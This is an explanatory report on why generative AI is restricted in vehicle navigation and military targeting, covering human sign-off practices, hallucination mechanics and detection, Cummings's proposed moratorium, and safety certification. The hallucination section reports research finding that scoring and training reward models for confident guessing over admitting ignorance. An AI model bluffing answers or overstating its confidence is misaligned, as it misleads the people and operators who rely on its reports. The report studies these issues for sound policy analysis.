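# Generative AI in autonomous navigation and military targeting: why it is restricted, and where a human must sign off

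## What is being restricted, and what a human sign-off is

Generative models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of examples to produce new content by predicting what is likely given their input. The content can be text, as with the large language models behind chatbots, or an image, a plan or a sequence of movements for a machine. Some of it is fluent but false, which is called hallucination, and nobody can yet reliably predict when this will happen. Many engineers and regulators, and some AI companies, therefore want to keep generative models out of decisions that can kill, especially steering vehicles and choosing military targets. Where they would allow these models, they want a person to approve the output before it takes effect. Other companies are already putting generative models into military vehicles and drones, so the exclusion is disputed and only partial.

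### From a camera image to a strike

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper by Cummings, argues for banning generative AI from weapons. It uses the example of a military drone whose software labels a truck as a tank. Image-recognition software very often assigns a wrong label with high confidence. The mistake may be harmless on a reconnaissance flight, but if the drone is delivering weapons, it can kill whoever is in the truck. That happens only if the mistake goes uncorrected through several steps between the camera and the explosion.

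The chain begins before take-off with a plan that sets out where the drone will fly, what it will look for and what it may attack. Generative models can already be used at this stage. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, has prototyped a team of AI agents for mission planning. An agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, and these agents are built on a language model. A commander can read the resulting plan and approve it or send it back.

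During flight, software could use a generative model to sharpen or fill in a blurred camera frame, at the risk of adding detail that was not in the scene. A person has little to approve at this point. Next, a recognition program usually labels the image from a fixed list of classes, though a model that takes in pictures and writes text could describe the scene in a sentence instead. An analyst viewing the same frame can accept or correct the label. This is the best point to catch an error, because the analyst can still check the label against the image.

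Staff or software then combine the label, now just a word, with maps and earlier reports, and a language model could write the summary. The supposed tank goes onto a list of targets with a priority and a suggested weapon, and a language model could draft that list too. An officer who approves the target at this stage may see the word "tank" and a confidence score but not the picture.

The remaining steps are the decision to attack and the attack itself. A generative model could plan the path to the target or issue the movement commands directly. A person can give or refuse the final approval, and can still call off the attack afterwards if the radio link holds. The damage report is also part of the sequence, since a false one can lead to a second strike. The military calls the whole sequence the "kill chain", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an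 Overhaul* cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

### Rules, classifiers and generative models

The term "AI" is too broad for deciding what to exclude. Much of the software in vehicles and weapons is rule-based, meaning that engineers write down the conditions and the responses. Drones that fly from one waypoint to the next work this way, as do attack drones that fly to stored coordinates and explode there, which needs only decades-old autopilot logic. Such software can be badly wrong, but only in ways that somebody wrote into it. Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who say that a waypoint-following drone "cannot misinterpret an instruction", while a system built from AI agents can.

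A trained classifier learns from data to assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories, and a trained controller learns from data to turn readings into steering or thrust. In March 2023 a self-driving Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cummings, the sensors had detected the bus, but the software did not correctly identify a vehicle with two rigid halves and a flexible joint, and in effect filtered out the rear half.

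A weapon with the same kind of software killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, investigators believe an operator programmed the Russian drone to fly to the gas station, and its software picked the final target on the approach. The target was probably propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise. The account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, but they had unusually good evidence because the onboard computer was unencrypted and they could read its code. Nothing in the account points to a generative model. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, so a wrong label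 did not cause the deaths.

A generative model has too many possible outputs to list. The most important kind for machines is the vision-language-action model. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes it as taking video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, then producing commands for the robot to execute. Scout AI (2025), an American defence start-up, announced a contract to install its model, Fury, on the US Army's Infantry Squad Vehicles. In February 2026 the company showed Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones in an attack on a target vehicle. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* contrasts this with earlier autonomy, which followed elaborate if-then flowcharts. Instead of ordering a machine ten metres forward, a commander can tell Fury to find the red vehicle, and Fury works out the rest. That description comes from the company,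 and a staged demonstration is weak evidence of how the system would behave in war.

Fury also keeps the low-level code that stabilizes each drone. A single drone can therefore contain all three kinds of software: a generative model that chooses where to go, a classifier that identifies what is there, and fixed rules that keep the aircraft level. A ban on "generative AI in weapons" has to specify which of these it covers. Cummings would exclude generative models from all three.

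Neural networks are the basis of both classifiers and generative models. With fixed settings, a trained network ordinarily returns the same answer to the same input, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware. Cummings, who separates kinds of software partly by whether they are deterministic, overstates the case by holding that neural networks give a different output on every run. Language models vary mainly because the surrounding software picks each next word partly at random, and a developer can turn that off. The range of possible outputs is a more persistent difference, since a tester can list every label a classifier might assign but not every plan a language model might write.

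### Advising, deciding and acting

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Cummings includes indirect harm, so the term also covers software that doesn't itself steer a vehicle or fire a weapon. Whether software is safety-critical depends on how it is used, so recognition software that is harmless in a video game is safety-critical in a drone that carries a bomb.

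Software that advises, usually called a decision-support system, gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person formally decides. If the software decides, it determines what will happen, for instance by committing a weapon to a target. If it acts, it carries the decision out. In the truck case, the advice is the word "tank" on an analyst's screen, the decision is the choice to attack, and the action is the dive. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) applies a similar gradation to civilian work. Alexander sees little need for oversight when a model makes pictures to replace clip art, but thinks summaries of medical results need a surrounding process that detects errors, and warns that turning spoken instructions directly into the movements of a car "could be extremely dangerous".

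Many restrictions treat advice as the safe end of this scale. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), exempts unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. A language model that drafts target lists for officers at a headquarters seems to fall outside the directive, although a false entry on the list can kill the same people as a false label on the drone. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

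### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in relation to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. A car that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver's consent has a human in the loop. If the car changes lanes by itself while the driver watches the road, the human is on the loop.

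The Pentagon's categories roughly match these positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The second phrase is open to interpretation. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, and one of them mistakes a passing truck for a tank, it is hard to maintain that a person selected that target.

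The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than generative AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably meets the definition. Whether a weapon is autonomous is therefore a separate question from what type of software it uses, and a rule about one need not restrict the other.

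The human's role is also partly a choice, since the same aircraft could move from one category to another with a change of orders. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because they can fly a whole mission alone. But according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target.

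### Three practices that go by the name of human review

A sign-off is a named person's approval, required before a machine's output may take effect. "Human review" is a looser term for at least three practices, which protect the people in the truck to very different degrees.

The strictest form of sign-off requires a human to approve each action. If a drone reports a tank, an operator looks at the report, and the drone does not act on it unless the operator approves. The Altius procedure works this way.

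Supervising a running system reverses the default, because the drone reports a tank and attacks it unless someone intervenes in time. An attack can go ahead because nobody was paying attention, so strictly speaking supervision is not a sign-off. Companies do not always distinguish the two. In the February demonstration, Scout AI (2026) had Fury submit its plan to the commander for approval before executing it. Fury then adjusted the plan as the situation changed and ordered follow-on actions by itself, while, in the company's words, "keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision". By the definitions above, that operator was on the loop. The machines may have carried out a somewhat different plan from the one the commander signed off.

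Authorising a deployment in advance is the most remote form of human sign-off. A person approves a type of weapon, a mission or an area, and the system chooses individual targets later. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. People had even less involvement in a Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia. The drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have supervised it, and the last human decision was to send it to a gas station. Experts cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) say these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, but a person had still authorised the attack.

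Confusing these practices has misled specialists too. The US Department of Defense does not require a human in the loop for every weapon that contains AI, though Cummings writes that it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says this requirement "doesn't even exist", and the Congressional Research Service agrees. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean control of each strike. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must authorise the system in advance, once before development and again before fielding.

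### What keeps generative AI out

No single rule excludes generative models from vehicles and weapons. There are four separate situations, and in one of them the models are not excluded.

Official rules mostly address autonomy, whatever the type of model. The Pentagon bases its definitions on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. United Nations talks have yet to produce a binding rule. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations at the session that ended in March 2026 still disagreed sharply over wording that would require human judgment and control.

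Certification, the process by which assessors accept a system as safe enough to use, is a different kind of obstacle. Alexander writes that engineers have almost none of the guarantees for generative models in direct control that safety-critical software has come to depend on. Research might one day supply the missing evidence, but the lack of it stops a product only where someone demands that evidence.

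Companies can refuse particular uses. OpenAI cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a gun that obeyed spoken commands. Cummings notes that shortly before, Anduril had announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect, assess and respond to aerial threats. A company that refuses a use can lose government business. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over, among other things, the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Secretary of Defense then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

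| Means of exclusion | What it does in practice |
|---|---|
| Law and official policy | Restricts weapons by the operator's role, whatever the software; US policy allows autonomous weapons. |
| Certification practice | Holds back systems whose makers cannot supply the usual safety guarantees, where anyone requires them. |
| Company terms | Bar certain uses of one supplier's model; a customer may find another supplier. |
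| None | Fury plans and directs attacks by drones, with a commander approving the initial plan. |

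## How generative models make errors, and why the errors are hard to predict

Engineers lack safety guarantees for generative models largely because of how these models produce output. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing how likely every possible next piece is. No step in this procedure checks whether the result is true.

### How a model chooses its words

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the text so far. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

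pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out.

Suppose a drone photographs a truck, and a model that reads images must complete the sentence "The vehicle is a ...". For simplicity, its vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probability of "tank" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

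| Temperature | "tank" | "truck" | "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

In the last step, sampling, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it outputs "tank" if the number is below 0.665, "truck" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "bus" otherwise. The software adds the chosen word to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

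The 66.5% is the probability the model assigns to a word, given the picture and its training data. An officer who sees it on a screen could easily mistake it for the probability that the vehicle is a tank.

### Determinism, reliability and predictability

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, reliable if it rarely fails, and predictable if someone can tell beforehand when it will fail. A machine can have one of these properties without the others, though people often confuse them. A compass that always points ten degrees west of north is deterministic and always wrong, but a navigator who knows the error can correct for it.

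Developers can make sampling repeatable by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so by convention it means always taking the word with the highest score. Fixing the seed keeps the sampling but repeats the same "random" numbers, because the software computes them from that starting value.

In the truck example, a temperature of zero wrongly produces "tank" every time, whereas sampling would produce "truck" on about a quarter of the attempts. Setting the temperature to zero makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. Even repeatability is of limited use in flight, because a moving camera hardly ever records exactly the same frame twice, and the next frame may get different scores.

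On ordinary servers, rounding can also make a model's output less repeatable. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) switched sampling off and ran four small open models on twelve configurations that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests the computer handles together). With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations.

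The answers often varied because two possible next words had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on a different configuration "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that word on. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation that users see to batch size, the number of user requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on traffic, and it changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. Keeping that order fixed solves the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a working version in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In tests of fifty trials, prompts that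 had produced up to 18 different outputs produced only one. The program can also reproduce sampled outputs if the user fixes the seed. These changes slowed the program by about 34% on average.

Without such measures, the differences are rare but do occur. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports on thousands of completions from OpenAI's service in 2025, where outputs diverged at a small number of positions despite fixed seeds. A drone that runs a model on its own computer, one request at a time, should largely avoid the traffic problem, but it would still make the same recognition errors, such as mistaking certain trucks for tanks.

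### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

The paper first explains errors statistically. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to distinguish them from invalid ones. The paper proves that a model's rate of erroneous output is at least about twice its error rate in making that distinction, less some correction terms that are small in the relevant cases. A model can learn to distinguish valid from invalid statements where facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first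 stage of training, in which it only learns to imitate text.

Such facts matter in targeting too. A model can't infer from the other buildings in a street which one became a clinic last week, so without a current source it can only produce a plausible answer.

Despite this result, a model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything. According to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers test their models discourages such answers. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know." Developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others.

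A related weakness is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training leaves models fairly well calibrated in a statistical sense. In later training, however, people rate the model's answers and often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this rewards confident fabrication, and that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct.

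Evidence on how predictable these errors are is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though the proof does not show how often errors occur in a particular job. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, one in five of the targets it reported with 80% confidence would be false, and an officer could not tell which ones from the confidence score.

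### When the world differs from the training data

An error rate measured in testing holds only for situations like those in the test. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. Cummings gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which gave wrong answers to questions about driving in Australia because it did not account for traffic on the left.

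Training aggravates the problem by rewarding a model for matching typical cases. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this smooths away rare situations that a system must handle to operate safely, such as several disruptions at once or a sensor that is slowly failing. It concludes that average performance is a weak guide to safety where rare failures cause most of the harm.

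Generative models might also help with distribution shift. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, points out that designers of older adaptive machines had to foresee each situation, whereas a generative model could apply its broad knowledge of the world across settings. A model that describes a whole scene could conceivably help a weapon distinguish a fighter from a surrendering soldier. But the policy note also warns that a model may misread the scene, and that nobody has robust methods for estimating how likely an untrustworthy output is.

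In war, enemies cause some of the shift deliberately. They can camouflage tanks, build decoys or, as Boulanin notes, tamper with the data that a model learns from. Tests done before the war can't fully represent an enemy who is looking for the model's weak points.

### How well hallucination detectors work

If a system could detect its own hallucinations, it could withhold the doubtful outputs or pass them to a person. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so that different wordings of one claim count once. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

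H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

If six of ten sampled descriptions of the truck mean "tank", three mean "truck" and one means "bus", the entropy H is about 0.90 (with natural logarithms), and the system can flag the case for a person to check. If all ten mean "tank", H is zero and the system doesn't flag the false label. The method catches answers that vary because the model has no firm basis for any of them. Researchers call these answers confabulations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they are only a subset of hallucinations.

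Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers from four small models. They used a standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the model. Many wrong answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, had an entropy of almost zero, and the researchers call these answers "confidently wrong".

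A measure with a respectable AUROC can also fail when few errors are allowed. Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy and similar measures on one model's answers to a set of biomedical questions. They found no cut-off that kept errors to 15% or less of the accepted answers while still accepting a useful share of answers. Choosing military targets would require a far lower limit than 15%.

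Combining several signals works better than using semantic entropy alone. Phillips and colleagues added a second detector, trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be correct, which generally improved the results. On a different set of questions, *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 signals. Developers tend to find comparisons that flatter their own methods, but both studies indicate that entropy alone is not enough.

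Neither result transfers easily to weapons. The models Phillips and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading ones, and the questions had short answers that a researcher could look up. The second detector also needs examples with known correct answers, and an army has few of those at the start of a war.

### How errors compound

A model that plans and flies a mission makes many choices in a row. If each choice is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n choices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1% per choice, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5% over 100 choices and about 63% over 1,000.

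The steps in a real task are seldom independent, because each output becomes part of the next input. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent in which changing a few tokens turns a command to look up an order into one to escalate the case. The agent then receives different information and takes a different path. This dependence does not necessarily make the first error more likely, but it can make further errors more likely after the first one occurs. A drone that has recorded a truck as a tank may then interpret the cars behind the truck as a military convoy. Later steps can also correct an error, for example if the agent compares its label with a second photograph.

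Errors that share a cause can be concentrated in fewer missions. If low sun blinds the camera on one mission in a thousand, and all hundred steps then go wrong, the error rate per step is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of missions contain any error. The figure of 9.5%, which assumes independent errors, would be much too high.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can overstate their reliability. Two checks that each miss one error in a thousand will together miss only one in a million if their failures are independent. If low sun causes both to miss the same errors, they will still miss one in a thousand. Asking the same model twice is therefore a poor second check, and drones that run the same model are prone to the same errors.

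### Cummings's case for a moratorium

Cummings combines several of these weaknesses into an argument against generative AI in weapons. The paper, presented at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, ranks the reasoning a machine needs on four levels. A drone needs only skill to stay balanced in the air, but it also needs rules to stay within an area and take pictures. It needs knowledge when no rule fits and it must make a new plan, and expertise when even the basic facts are in doubt and there is no obvious solution. Each level builds on the one below and involves more uncertainty.

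The loss of an American MQ-9 drone in 2023 shows that rules don't cover every situation. A Russian jet flew close to the drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and time delays kept its remote crew from stepping in.

Cummings illustrates expertise with a case from the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The US said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, but people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decides on such a strike must quickly consider what the plant used to make, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and whether the sign was a deception.

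Conventional automation and trained recognition software handle skills and rules well enough for drones to fly routinely. According to Cummings, no drone can handle the two levels above these, which is why people supervise drones remotely. Some developers hope that adding a generative model will fill this gap. She argues that these models imitate human reasoning but do not reason consistently, and that they do worst in unfamiliar situations, where the upper two levels matter most.

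Hallucination also adds uncertainty. Cummings distinguishes uncertainty caused by random processes, which is thought to be irreducible, from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which developers can reduce. The two are hard to separate in neural networks. She does not expect human supervision to solve the problem, because frequent false reports would overwhelm operators and weapons leave them little time to respond.

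She therefore proposes a moratorium on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, and would extend it to every safety-critical system. It would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have realistic places to test. She thinks hallucinations can't be eliminated, but engineers could compensate for ones they can predict. For example, if they knew that shadows in tunnels make a car detect objects that aren't there, they could fit brighter headlights.

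Cummings's paper also contains a serious objection to the proposed moratorium. Developers did not learn that self-driving cars brake for non-existent objects until the cars had driven on real roads, and she doubts that simulation alone could ever make a generative model ready for battle. A moratorium might therefore prevent developers from gaining the experience they need before it can be lifted. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges that government and industry would fund jointly. Test ranges would help, though bad weather is easier to reproduce there than the tactics of an inventive enemy.

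### How the argument holds up

Cummings overstates when she says that neural networks vary on every run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a "tractable engineering problem". This hardly affects her conclusion, because a model that repeats exactly can still have errors that nobody has found.

Her performance figures are a bigger weakness, since most of them describe GPT-4. She cites success rates of about 12% for planning without significant human help and 10.3% for planning routes, and hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. These figures were fair evidence about that model, but they are weak evidence of what a current one can do. Her claim that generative AI struggles with mathematics was already out of date when her paper appeared in 2025, the year models performed at gold-medal level in mathematical Olympiads.

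Models have also become better at recalling facts. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a set of difficult factual questions. The score rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and ignores refusals. The best models then scored slightly above zero, which means they were right barely more often than wrong. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the updated test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the progress is real.

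Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. The published figures imply a rate of more than half for Fable 5.2, about 12 out of 21. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, so developers can evidently train a model to guess much less. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows a lot, because it could simply decline most hard questions, and a very small model has the next lowest rate, at 8%. These figures also don't measure how well a model recognises a truck from the air.

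Lowering a model's average error rate would address part of the case for a moratorium. Operators would have fewer false reports to deal with, and errors would kill fewer people if armies used the weapons no more often than before. But a lower average doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to predict. For example, if 50 of the 10,000 aerial pictures in a test set show water tankers, a model that labels all 50 as tanks and everything else correctly is 99.5% accurate. Yet it would mark every tanker delivering water to a refugee camp as a target. A later version could make half as many errors on other vehicles in the field and still mislabel the tankers.

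Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured this difference between accuracy and dependability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored how consistent each model's results were from run to run, how well it withstood small changes, and how closely its confidence matched its success. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but these scores improved only a little. They left the severity of harm out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise look good on average. The study predates the newest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

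Predictability is a demanding standard, however, and Cummings applies it unevenly. She says there is no consensus on when or why ordinary image-recognition networks detect objects that aren't there, yet her moratorium covers only generative models. Human soldiers also make unpredictable mistakes, so singling out generative models requires a further reason. One is their high error rates, though these are falling. A better one is their enormous range of possible outputs, which makes testing harder however accurate the models become.

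A more attainable requirement would be that a system recognise doubtful cases and decline to act on them. This would work better for attack drones than for cars, because holding fire usually harms no civilians, while a car at speed still has to steer. The system would have to catch confident errors as well as uncertain ones, which semantic entropy cannot do.

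## Why safety is hard to prove, and what certification standards accept

Even a system that declines doubtful cases will fail to recognize some of them, so somebody has to decide how many of these failures are tolerable. Safety engineers base the tolerable failure rate on the severity of the harm a failure could cause.

### From severity to a failure rate

In civil aviation, the most severe failures are classed as catastrophic, meaning they would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Regulators allow each possible catastrophic failure to occur at most about once per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from accident history. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million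 flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

Standards allow milder failures to happen more often. The table shows European targets for large aircraft and how thoroughly developers must test the related software under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of the failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | What tests must exercise |
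|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement in the code |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set share of the code |

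Many other industries use the Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases and level 4 in 0.001% to 0.01% (Khlaaf and West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). A model that is right 99% of the time fails in 1% of cases, which is on the boundary between the two lowest levels.

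Engineers apply these limits to a whole function, so an unreliable component can be acceptable if an independent one catches its errors. A runtime guard, a simple component that blocks unsafe commands, is meant to catch them. A generative model must meet the strictest target in full only if its error alone could cause the catastrophe.

### How much testing a target demands

The obvious way to prove a low failure rate is to run the system for a long time and count failures. Suppose the chance of failure in any hour is p, and failures in different hours are independent. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate p would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C:

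(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the test must last about 3/p hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft for about 342 years.

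*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

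A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would fail this test 19 times out of 20, because it would be expected to cause three deaths in 275 million miles. Even a car twice as safe would fail almost four times out of five. If one death occurs, the car must drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require enough driving to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish how safe cars are in terms of deaths before they go on sale. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than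 the human rate. Robotaxi companies now collect miles far faster than any test fleet could in 2016, but they do it by carrying passengers on public roads.

Failures are also harder to count for weapons than for cars. A fatal car crash is difficult to overlook, but nobody may ever establish that a drone strike hit a truck misidentified as a tank.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

The formula assumes that nothing changes during the test. If the company with a hundred cars releases new software every month, its cars will drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. Adding up the miles from all versions is valid only if no update made the cars more dangerous, which is part of what the test was supposed to show.

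When engineers change conventional software, they can work out which parts the change affects, repeat the tests for those parts and keep the evidence for the rest. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, can change all its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A version that is better at recognising water tankers may therefore be worse at recognising ambulances. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in their operating context.

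Earlier evidence usually keeps some value, however. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, thinks Kalra and Paddock should have asked how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have. Suppose engineers are 90% sure a new car is ten times safer than human drivers, but see a 10% chance that it is ten times more dangerous. The safe car would have a 98% chance of driving 20 million miles without a death, and the dangerous car an 11% chance. By Bayes' rule, driving that far without a death would raise the engineers' confidence from 90% to almost 99%.

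This takes far less than 275 million miles, but only because the engineers started with 90%. They must justify that figure with evidence from the design of the car and reconsider it after every update.

### What certification uses instead of test hours

Aircraft makers have never flown 3 billion hours to test a piece of software. DO-178C, published in 2011, requires evidence of how they built and checked the software, with more evidence at higher assurance levels. It does not require them to show a failure rate for the software.

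Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by turning its engines' thrust forwards. They must not open in flight, so a simplified requirement might be that they open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Developers trace this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that an assessor can find code that serves no requirement.

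Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here, to check that the reversers open when both conditions hold, stay closed when only the wheels are on the ground, and stay closed when only the lever is pulled.

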